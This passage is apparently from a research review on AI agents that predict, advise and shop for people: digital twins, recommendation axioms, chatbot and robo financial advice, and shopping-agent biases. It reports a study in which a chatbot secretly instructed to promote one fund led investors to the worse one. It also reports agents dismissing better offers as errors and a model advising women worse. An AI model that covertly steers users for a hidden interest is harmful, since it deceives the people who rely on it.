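Two earlier studies had suggested that twins were much better. Toubia and colleagues, who collected the 500 answers that Peng and colleagues later used, tested twins on questions they had held back. Peng and colleagues report that the twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. But Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test and found that giving everyone the average answer scored 93% by the same measure.

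In the other study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans by voice for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. They first reported that the resulting twins predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The current version of the paper uses a newer LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares several kinds of information. The figures below are for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances.

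| Prediction method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with an interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

With both kinds of information, these twins closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and people's consistency in their own answers. This is stronger evidence of learning about individuals than the original 85%, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by that measure.

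These results probably differ from Peng and colleagues' in large part because the questions were different. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and other subjects that people also discuss when they talk about their lives. The interviews contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The researchers had removed questions that overlapped too closely, but a person who mentions being a full-time student still gives a strong clue about whether they have a boss. Peng and colleagues asked more often about unfamiliar situations. The interview format seems to matter less, since survey answers worked just as well. Anthropic also used intake interviews to prepare the agents in Project Deal, a market described in a later section.

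Adding surveys and interviews did not help twins predict decisions about real money. In five economic games, participants could share money, trust another player with it or contribute to a common pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions by twins with both surveys and interviews were off by 0.29 on average. The error was 0.27 for twins with only demographic facts and 0.28 for simply predicting the average choice. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, by contrast, as few as two lottery choices helped an agent predict a person's other lottery choices. An agent that will spend someone's money may therefore learn more from a few similar decisions than from that person's life story, although no one has compared the two directly.

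Product reviews might supply such evidence. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built twins from people's Reddit posts and report that the twins predicted users' preferences with 87.73% accuracy. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest checking whether such twins do better than always choosing the most popular product.

### Newer models

Newer LLMs have not reliably made better twins. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1, with a correlation of 0.23. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on Toubia and colleagues' data. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, about the same as in the original study, and most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30.

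The models differed more in how many human biases they reproduced. Of 16 effects found in the human participants, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 and Gemma 4 only 5. The twins were often more rational than people. In one task, every model always chose the option most likely to win, while only 30% of people did.

This may be an advantage or a serious fault in an agent. Someone who keeps picking a losing option would probably be glad if an agent picked the better one. But in a vaccination scenario that about 45% of people typically refuse, the twins of five models refused only 0.2% to 9.4% of the time. Psychologists attribute the human refusals to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than harm from doing nothing. Many people who refuse would not accept that they had made an error, and an agent that behaved like these twins would consent on their behalf.

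### An AI that may misread the menu

An agent might know a person's preferences and still choose badly because it misunderstands the options. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) examines what a user can infer from such an agent's recommendations. In the paper's example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation from the economics literature. The AI may rank papers exactly as the user would, but it interprets "economics literature" too broadly and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

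In the model, the user offers a menu *S*, the AI interprets it as *I*(*S*), and it recommends whichever item in *I*(*S*) it ranks highest. The interpretation can leave out items or add ones that were never on the menu. The only requirement is that a larger menu never leads the AI to consider fewer things:

if *S* ⊆ *T*, then *I*(*S*) ⊆ *I*(*T*)

This is enough to reveal part of the AI's ranking. Suppose an AI recommends the pizzeria when it is the only restaurant on the menu and the Thai restaurant when the menu has both. It must have considered the pizzeria both times, so it ranks the Thai restaurant higher. Kops and Tsakas prove that an AI's recommendations fit the model if and only if preferences inferred in this way never form a cycle, a condition they call No Shifted Cycles.

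The AI's recommendations may not reveal the rest of its ranking. Suppose it never recommends the sushi restaurant and suggests pizza even when sushi is the only option. It might rank sushi last, or it might rank sushi first but never recognise it as an option. Its ranking would appear to match that of a user who also prefers Thai food to pizza, although the two may disagree about sushi.

Even if an AI always recommends something from the menu, its recommendations reveal nothing about its ranking if it can overlook any other item and larger menus can lead it to consider fewer items. It may have picked an item because it ranked it highest or because it noticed nothing else.

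Kops and Tsakas show that one can fully recover the ranking under a stronger condition, double monotonicity, which requires the AI to consider a smaller set only when the actual menu is smaller. The AI can then make only one kind of mistake: mixing up items consistently, for example by always taking the sushi restaurant for the pizzeria and vice versa. A user could detect this by offering the AI one restaurant at a time.

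To rule out mix-ups as well, the model adds idempotence, which means that interpreting a menu a second time changes nothing. The AI then reads every menu correctly, and its recommendations satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard economic test of consistency. For example, an AI that picks Thai from one menu that includes pizza never picks pizza from another menu that includes Thai. The test checks only consistency, so the user still has to compare the AI's ranking with their own.

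The model has a problem similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's, except that the AI is now the one being observed. A strange recommendation may come from a strange ranking or from a misreading, and the user can't tell which without some assumption about misreadings. Kops and Tsakas also assume that the AI always gives the same recommendation for the same menu. LLMs can give different answers to the same request, so a real user would have to offer each menu several times.

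## Investments and insurance: delegation where the result can be measured in money

An agent that copies a person's choices may copy their mistakes, and the choices alone can't show which ones are mistakes. Some financial decisions avoid this problem because one option is what economists call dominated, meaning worse on every count. If two funds track the same index and one always pays out less after fees, nobody who wants more money should pick it, whatever they think about risk. Researchers can compare how often people choose dominated options with and without advice, and they don't need to know people's tastes to show that bad advice cost them money.

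### Two index funds

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment built around such a choice. Investors received 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods. At the start, they chose a fixed amount, *x*, to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into savings without interest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

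payout from A = (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × growth

payout from B = (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × growth

Growth depends on the index, so it is the same for both funds and can't affect which is better. An investor who pays in 50 gets 43.68 × growth from A and 42.68 × growth from B, so A is better whether the market rises or falls. At 100, the figures are 89.18 for A and 91.18 for B, and B is better for anyone paying in 67 or more.

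Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Others consulted a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Without telling these investors, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote one of the funds, picked at random. When it promoted the better fund, the share of investors choosing correctly rose by 23.6 percentage points. When it promoted the worse one, the share fell by 29.3 points. When the researchers simply asked the model to find the better fund, it was right 99% of the time.

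Among people who invested 67 or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, compared with 28.1% of those who invested less. Many may have looked for the lower management fee, a rule that is right only for the larger investors. Good advice from the neutral chatbot raised the share of smaller investors who chose correctly to 74.4%. Bad advice lowered the share to 48.4% among larger investors, even though most of that group chose correctly without advice.

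### Human advisers and a disclosed interest

Some investors used a chatbot that supposedly came from their bank. Others got advice from people, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting. The table shows how many chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
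| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than ordinary participants. Their lead over professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors consulted a professional. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9, and the chatbots averaged 6.2 against 4.7 for the humans. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results, which reduces the concern that a model might rate its own prose more highly.

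Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Knowing this had no detectable effect, but the investors did not know which fund earned the bonus, so they could not tell which way to correct for it. Sponsored products in chat, covered later, allow a more direct test of disclosure.

Averaged over the possible market outcomes, choosing the wrong fund also cost an investor at most about 9 pence, so people had little reason to check the advice. They might check more carefully if their own pensions were at stake, but small differences in real fees are also easy to ignore and can add up to large losses over decades.

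Customer satisfaction ratings would have revealed little of the harm. Investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. As a more direct safeguard, Greubel and colleagues propose that a firm should not recommend a dominated product unless it documents something about the client that makes the product suitable.

### Automated investment advice

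Robo-advice is software that recommends a portfolio and often carries out the trades. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied a tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in 2015. The tool loaded a client's shares, used three years of prices to calculate a portfolio with a good balance of return and risk, and could include as many as 15 other stocks. The client could then make all the trades with one click.

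Simple arithmetic shows who should gain most from such a tool. If *n* stocks each have volatility σ and move independently, an equal mix of them has volatility

σ/√*n*

If stocks each have a volatility of 30% and move independently, holding two equally weighted stocks instead of one cuts a portfolio's volatility to 21%, while going from ten to eleven cuts it only from 9.5% to 9.0%. Real stocks tend to move together, so the reductions are smaller, but people with very few stocks still have the most to gain from adding another.

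The results mostly followed this pattern. Clients who had held one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Clients who had held more than ten ended up with slightly fewer, and their portfolios became a little less volatile. They also traded more and paid more in fees, without earning better returns. Across all clients, the tool reduced the disposition effect, the habit of selling winning stocks and keeping losing ones, by about 30%. Some of this reduction may be automatic, since the trades the software suggests don't follow that pattern.

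A client who had just decided to take investing seriously might have diversified without the tool. To account for this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote the tool, and compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who did not pick up. Most of the results held, but the fall in volatility disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out clients who answered but declined to use the tool. The evidence that the tool spread people's money across more stocks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made their portfolios safer.

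Later evidence from the US fund company Vanguard also shows uneven benefits. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* found the largest gains among clients who had little investment experience, held a lot of cash or traded heavily before signing up. Clients who had been in expensive actively managed funds also gained significantly.

### Choosing a drug insurance plan

Insurance is harder to judge than the two index funds, because a plan that costs more may offer something in return. *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports a randomised trial of advice on Medicare Part D, the subsidised prescription drug insurance used mainly by older Americans. Participants in California could choose from 22 plans for 2017. An online tool imported their prescriptions from their medical records and estimated what each plan would cost them.

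One group saw these costs and the government's star rating for each plan's quality. Another group also saw a score that combined the two, with the top three plans marked as recommended. A control group got links to public sources of help.

In the control group, 28% of people switched plans, compared with about 10% nationally, so the trial had attracted active shoppers. Offering the tool with scores raised switching by 8 percentage points and lowered expected costs by $94 more than in the control group. Among those who logged in, the saving was $116. Offering it without scores raised switching by only 1 point and saved about half as much, and neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

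The savings are estimates based on the drugs people already took. Someone who later needed a new drug could have paid more in the cheaper plan. People may also have good reasons to pay extra for an insurer with better service.

The scores combined two numbers that both groups could see, so they added no new facts about the plans. Yet people chose as if an extra quality star were worth about $740 without the scores and about $480 with them. Bundorf and colleagues conclude that the scores changed how people valued the plans' features. But people could have made the same choices by trusting the scores without changing how much they valued quality. Removing the scores the following year and asking people to choose again would help distinguish the two explanations.

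### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

The insurance tool could help only people willing to use it, and psychologists have found evidence both that people distrust algorithms and that they favour them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants make forecasts, such as predicting from applications how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make similar forecasts and saw the correct answers. Participants then chose whether their pay should depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even though it had done better than the human forecasters. They seemed to forgive human errors more easily.

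Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. The researchers measured how far people moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A person who first guesses 70 kg, is advised 80 kg and settles on 74 kg gives the advice a weight of 0.4. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

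These findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of the experiments compared it with other people's advice. Participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Someone might therefore trust an untested chatbot more than a stranger, then stop using it after one bad tip.

In recent studies, people have preferred getting advice to giving up the decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. An AI adviser suggested moves in one game, the AI commented on the player's own ideas in another, and an AI delegate could make the move itself in a third. The same model powered all three. Although 44% of players liked the adviser best and only 19%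 liked the delegate best, only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. Players often changed or ignored the adviser's suggestions, which were better on average than their own.

The evidence that the players who delegated gained from it is only suggestive, and some of the benefit went to the other players, so this does not prove that each player should have delegated.

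Greubel and colleagues cite two finance studies. In a 2025 experiment by Merkle, people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a professional. In a study by Yang and others, adding a human adviser made customers more willing to follow AI advice. Customers' politics may matter too. Temple Now's *New study examines users' preferences for AI-generated recommendations* (2026) describes six studies in which American conservatives accepted AI recommendations of films, music and recipes more readily than liberals did. The researchers think this is because such recommendations continue a person's past choices. In one of the studies, an advertisement for a music app had a click rate of 0.33% in conservative counties and 0.13% in liberal ones, but these rates are based on fewer than 70 clicks in total.

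### Who accepts the advice

The average benefit of advice depends on whether the people who follow it are the ones who would gain from it. Suppose half of a company's customers would save $300 by following its advice and the other half would save $20. If a quarter of each group follow it, the average saving is $40 per customer. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second follow it, a quarter of all customers still do so, but the average saving is only $19. In general,

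average benefit = average acceptance × average gain + covariance of acceptance and gain

The covariance is negative when those with the most to gain are the least likely to accept, and here it is −$21. Persuading another 10% of the first group would raise the average saving from $19 to $34. To get the same increase by improving the advice, the company would have to increase everyone's savings by almost 80%.

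In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) offered unbiased advice to about 8,000 clients of a German brokerage. Only about 5% accepted, and the clients who most needed advice were the least likely to. Those who accepted were more often male, older, wealthier and financially sophisticated. Even they hardly followed the advice, and their portfolios improved little.

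In the insurance trial, the researchers invited 29,451 patients and 1,185 enrolled. If all 1,185 had been offered the tool with scores and had saved the average $94, the savings would have been less than $4 per person invited. People who used that version were 27 percentage points more likely to switch plans than people who had access to it but never logged in. The tool caused 10 of those points, and the other 17 arose because its users were already more inclined to switch.

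Bundorf and colleagues also estimate that the tool would have raised switching by 3 to 4 points more among people who stayed out of the trial than among those who took part. The predicted effects were largest for people who were older, female or non-white, or who rarely used their online medical records. The trial was too small to confirm that effects differed between people, so this pattern is tentative.

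Wider acceptance of advice helps investors only if the advice is good. In the fund experiment, a neutral chatbot that promoted the better fund a fraction *q* of the time would lead 0.872*q* + 0.344(1 − *q*) of investors to choose correctly. This exceeds the 63.7% who did so without advice only if *q* is above about 0.56. A less persuasive chatbot would reduce both the benefit of correct advice and the harm from wrong advice.

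The quality of advice can depend on who asks. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for help with spending and investing, then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's answers every year. The advice was mostly sound. More than 99% of the simulated people owned shares, and nearly everyone over 30 built up substantial savings. Its weaknesses included advice to cut spending sharply after losing a job, even for people who had money to draw on.

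In the simulation, following the model's answers to men produced about 5% more wealth at retirement than following its answers to women, mainly because it told women to hold less in shares. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended shareholdings came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest came from the model, which gave different advice when the researchers changed only the stated gender. MIT Sloan puts the cost to women at roughly $50,000 by age 60. Shares are riskier, so the gap in average wealth overstates the loss to someone who dislikes risk. The simulation also assumes that everyone follows the advice, which the German brokerage's clients did not.

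### Skill, effort and interest

Someone who gets good advice may never learn to manage without it. Chak, Croxson and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice*, tested this in an experiment run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. According to Investment Executive, 3,500 people took part. They decided how to divide money among debts. Like the choice of fund, this problem has a best answer that doesn't depend on taste. If one large debt charges 30% a year and another charges 10%, paying £100 towards the first saves £30 in interest over a year, while splitting the £100 equally saves £20.

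Free access to a robo-adviser significantly improved people's repayments but barely improved the choices they later made without it, even when the adviser came with explicit tips. Chak and colleagues found that people who made every choice themselves learned the most, so using the tool displaced learning by practice. Former users fell back on common mistakes such as splitting payments equally between credit cards, according to Boston College (2025). This is evidence that people fail to gain a skill, not that they lose one they already have. This failure matters less if the tool will always be available and reliable.

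Many participants were willing to pay more for the tool than it saved them. They may have overestimated the savings, but Chak and colleagues suggest that making these decisions is mentally taxing. If so, measuring only the money saved understates the benefit of delegating.

There is little sign so far that people lose interest in these decisions when an algorithm helps. The Indian brokerage's clients logged in to their accounts about 10% more often after using the robo-adviser. In the insurance trial, people offered the tool with scores were 8 percentage points more likely to spend over an hour choosing a plan, and also more likely to be very satisfied with the process. In both cases, though, people had to approve the final choice. An agent that renewed someone's insurance every year without asking might have the opposite effect. Researchers could test this by letting agents renew people's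 plans for several years, then having those people choose a plan alone.

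## AI shopping agents: what they buy and why

A shopping agent can place the order itself, unlike the robo-adviser and the insurance tool. Most purchases have no option that is best for everyone. Researchers therefore often test these agents by changing something that should not matter, such as a product's place on the page, and checking whether the agent buys something else.

### A mock shop with shuffled positions

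Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop with eight products in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. An AI agent gets a screenshot of two rows of four products and buys one for a shopper who has given no particular requirements. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times per category, shuffling the products' positions each time.

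The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents often bought mostly a few products and never bought some of the others. The products bought most varied from model to model.

In a second experiment, the researchers also varied prices, ratings and review counts at random, and added badges to some products. They analysed the purchases with a logit model, in which a change with coefficient β multiplies the odds of a purchase by *e* to the power β. For Claude, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop has a β of 1.06, so it multiplies the odds by 2.9. This raises a product's chance of being bought from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 24%. The table shows the effect of each change on a product that starts with a 10% chance. The position and price rows are calculated from the published estimates.

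| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Some of these responses may be sensible, since a shop's endorsement can contain information about quality and a careful shopper might discount an advertisement. But in this shop the badges gave no information about quality because the researchers assigned them at random, and a product's row gave none either. Telling the agents to ignore position weakened its effect on Gemini but did not remove it, and made no clear difference to the other two models. Position also affected the agents' choices when they read a plain text list instead of a page.

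The "Sponsored" label lowers a product's sales only if its position on the page stays the same, and advertisers usually pay for a better position. Based on the estimates for Claude, a product that gained the label and moved from the bottom row to the top would be chosen about 25% of the time, up from 10%, so the advertisement would still increase sales.

Newer models were better at choosing the best listing when there was a clear one. When all eight listings were identical except that one cost 10% less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to buy the cheaper one in 32.5% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 always bought it. When the difference was a slightly higher rating instead, Sonnet 4 failed to buy the higher-rated listing in 28.7% of trials. In their explanations, agents sometimes dismissed a better offer as a display error or an outdated listing.

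A later poster from the same team, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reports the same general pattern: a product's position affects choices in ways that vary by model, a sponsored label makes the product less likely to be chosen, and the shop's endorsement makes it much more likely. Newer models also differ in what they are willing to pay for. In a hotel example from *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a cheaper three-star room, while DeepSeek-R1 7B and Phi-4 Mini chose a more expensive four-star one. Each model made the same choice when the order was reversed, so the difference seems to reflect different priorities, and which choice was right depends on the traveller.

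### Model updates and rewritten descriptions

Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished one while Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper. When they reran part of the experiment with the same products, market shares changed sharply. The Fitbit Versa watch lost 25.1 percentage points and a Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6. The most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row, while the finished one favoured the top.

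If many shoppers used this agent, a seller could lose a quarter of the market overnight after an update, with no change in the product or in what shoppers want. An observer who treated the purchases as revealed preferences would conclude that tastes had shifted.

Sellers can also adapt their listings to the agents. The researchers picked one product at random in each category and gave GPT-4.1 the product's features, a screenshot of the shop and the sales figures. They asked it to rewrite the product's title without inventing anything. On average, the new titles raised market share by 2.7 percentage points when Claude was the buyer, 5.6 when GPT-4.1 was and 4.8 when Gemini was. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few had very large ones.

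With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a desk pad gained the most share, 21.8 points. The suggested titles called it "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front. The same change raised its share by 5.3 points with Claude and by a statistically insignificant 2.0 points with Gemini, so a seller might need to write a separate title for each model. Only one seller in each category rewrote its title, and the gains could shrink if all eight sellers did.

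### Ratings, prices and nudges

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared the shopping choices of AI agents and people. Their software, ABxLab, alters web pages before an agent reads them. Agents viewed two similar products in separate tabs and put one in the cart. In some trials, one product's page also had a nudge, such as "This product is a best seller!" The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and had 30 people make 1,500 choices between the same products.

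The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for four of the models and for people.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

Most agents responded to ratings far more strongly than people did. When two products had the same rating, price often determined the choice, and Llama 4 Maverick became 93 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper one. Which product was cheaper mattered much more than how much cheaper it was. GPT-4.1 Nano mostly ignored ratings and prices and chose whichever product was shown first.

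Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. But in their own data, nine of the 17 models had a smaller estimated response to nudges than people did. Models responded much more strongly to nudges when the two products had the same price and rating, with GPT-5's response rising to 53.3 points, but the researchers did not test people under those conditions. The human estimates are also imprecise because they come from only 30 people.

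The researchers then gave six of the models a sentence about the user. When it said that the user distrusted experts, the effect of expert endorsements almost disappeared. When it said that the user was on a tight budget, other features counted for little next to price. Instructions therefore protect users from some nudges, but models can follow them too rigidly. Someone who mentions a tight budget probably still doesn't want to save $1 by buying a much worse kettle.

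Common sales tactics gave less consistent results in Sabbah and Acar's *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents* (2026). They tested eight, including countdown timers, vouchers, crossed-out prices and "Only 2 left!". Only star ratings reliably influenced agents as they do people, and some tactics put agents off. According to the Global Retail Alliance, Sabbah and Acar tested models from OpenAI (GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and each model shopped 1,000 times for each product. These results are compatible with ABxLab's, where the strongest nudge was an endorsement from the review site Wirecutter, because an agent that ignores countdown timers can still be influenced by reviews.

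The share of agents that choose a product is also a poor measure of a nudge's strength. If two nudges each get a product chosen almost every time, their shares look the same even if one nudge is much stronger. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) raised the price of the nudged product until agents chose it over an otherwise identical one only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials, mostly with models from the GPT-4o generation. Six nudges that each got the product chosen at least 95% of the time at equal prices were worth anywhere from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. At the top of that range, agents would choose headphones with the nudge at $121.40 as often as the same headphones without it at $100.

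The agent paid one of its largest premiums for a product labeled "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one labeled "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although both labels give the same return rate. Paying extra for wording alone is harder to defend than paying extra for an expert's recommendation.

Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply much larger values, with the "Overall Pick" badge offsetting a price increase of 65% to 138%. But they calculated these figures from a formula fitted to choices among eight different products. Buecheler and colleagues tested the nudge directly against a price difference, which is a better way to measure its value, at least between two identical products.

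None of these experiments measured what a real buyer gained or lost. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns against treating a model's choice of product as a measure of the user's benefit.

### Why a shared bias matters more

A bias that would have little effect across many human buyers can determine what a whole market buys if everyone uses the same agent. Suppose 1,000 buyers choose between two kettles at the same price. Every buyer values kettle A at $1 more than kettle B, but B is listed first, and being listed first makes a product seem worth $2 more.

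The people also misjudge the difference between the kettles by random amounts, typically about $20 in either direction. Some overrate A and others overrate B, so most of these errors cancel out in total sales. Copies of one agent make no random errors, but they all have the same $2 bias.

| | Sales of B without the bias | Sales of B with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 480 | 520 |
| 1,000 copies of one agent | 0 | 1,000 |

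The bias toward the first option shifts 40 of the people's purchases and all 1,000 of the agents' purchases to kettle B, the worse one. The agents would otherwise do much better than the people, because none of them would buy B, but the bias makes them lose $1,000 in total, compared with $520 for the people. B's seller also gains 25 times as many sales from being first when the buyers are agents, and so has a much stronger reason to pay for the position.

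Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, makes the same argument about exploitation. A trick that sways some people fails on others, but a widely used agent gives sellers a single predictable target. Real agents are less uniform than the ones in the kettle example. Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top row 77% of the time in Allouah and colleagues' shop, and buyers use different models and give them different instructions. This variation spreads the errors out. A shared error is also easier to fix, because a developer can correct every copy at once.

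### Platforms and sellers that exploit the same bias

A platform can profit from an agent's position bias by selling the top places, and sellers can profit by writing descriptions that agents favour. Affonso simulated a market in which the platform and sellers learn these strategies by trial and error, without communicating or knowing that the bias exists. The market has six sellers of differing quality, one platform and one AI shopper. The shopper is a formula based on measured biases, not an actual language model.

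Affonso measured consumer surplus as the quality of the purchase minus its price. In the starting market, the platform ranked products by quality and sellers did not manipulate their descriptions. Consumer surplus fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned and by 37.1% when both the platform and the sellers learned. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned. Better sellers had higher profit margins and could spend more on their descriptions. The most heavily promoted products therefore tended to be good ones, as long as the platform ranked by quality.

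The platform's ranking therefore determined whether the sellers' efforts helped or harmed buyers. Buyers still benefited when sellers' payments made up 67% of the ranking score, but they lost heavily when payments made up all of it. Affonso describes this as a switch with no intermediate state. However, the reported tests include no values between 67% and 100%, so they can't show where the harm begins or how suddenly.

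The 37.1% also doesn't measure the harm of replacing human shoppers with agents, because the simulation starts from an ideal market. Real platforms already sell prominent positions, and people also tend to choose from the top of a list. The legal point doesn't depend on the exact figure, because competition authorities usually look for evidence that companies coordinated, and the companies in this simulation never do.

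### What an agent's questions reveal

Sellers could also learn from a buyer's agent how much that buyer would pay. To shop well, an agent needs to know something about its user, and that knowledge affects the questions it asks. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested how much a seller could learn this way. An AI buyer shopped for headphones by talking to an AI seller. Another AI then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

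In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a description of an invented customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights and wants a reliable premium product. In the other half, it had only a budget and an instruction to keep it secret. The researchers assigned each customer a maximum price between $50 and $500.

Estimates of what a customer would pay rose by an average of $1.00 for each extra dollar the customer would actually pay when the agent had a description of the customer, but by only 21 cents when it had a secret budget. The typical error was $48 with a description and $92 with a budget. Even after every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions was removed from the transcripts, the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. An agent shopping for a student may treat a $40 difference as important, while an agent shopping for a consultant never mentions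 it.

Telling the agent to keep secrets can't easily prevent this, because the agent reveals the information by doing its job. Alavi and Nozari suggest sending requests through an anonymous intermediary or rotating customer profiles, though both would make the service less personalized.

The researchers wrote the customer descriptions to suggest particular budgets, and real people's descriptions may be less revealing. The experiment shows that sellers could learn what buyers would pay. It did not test whether buyers would end up paying more, because the AI seller did not use the estimates to set prices. The risk is greatest where prices are negotiable, as they were in Project Deal, a market of bargaining agents covered later.

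### When prices respond to better choices

Even an agent with no biases could leave some buyers worse off, because sellers may change their prices once agents do the choosing. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) studies this in a theoretical model with three products, one each of high, middle and low quality. A platform hosts two of them, and shoppers without AI see only those two. People comparing products give too much weight to whichever of price or quality stands out. The AI knows each shopper's tastes and can also find the third product. It either recommends the two best options or picks the best one itself.

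Accurate choices can raise prices. Suppose the better of two products is worth $30 more to a buyer, but the buyer focuses on price and acts as if it were worth only $20 more. Its seller can then charge up to $20 extra, and at that price the buyer gains $10. An agent that values quality correctly would pay up to $30 extra. If the seller raises its price to match, the buyer's gain disappears. In the full model, access to the third product can push prices down again, so the overall effect depends on which products the platform hosts and how close they are in quality.

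A shortlist can also hurt a buyer when it includes the best product and that product has become cheaper.

| Product | Value to the buyer | Price without AI | Price with AI | Gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | $100 | $60 | $58 | $42 |
| Middle quality | $80 | Not on the platform | $45 | $35 |
| Low quality | $50 | $35 | $33 | $17 |

Without AI, the buyer sees the high- and low-quality products, notices the large difference in quality and buys the better one, for a gain of $40. The AI recommends the high- and middle-quality products. These are close in quality, so the price difference stands out and the buyer chooses the cheaper one, gaining $35 when $42 was possible. An AI that bought the best product for the buyer would avoid this mistake, but sellers would respond to that too.

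Guo and colleagues find that either kind of AI increases both the platform's profit and buyers' total surplus in some conditions. In others, the platform's preferred AI design leaves both lower than without AI. The results apply to a market with three products and known tastes, and nobody has yet tested them with real prices.

### Whose agent it is

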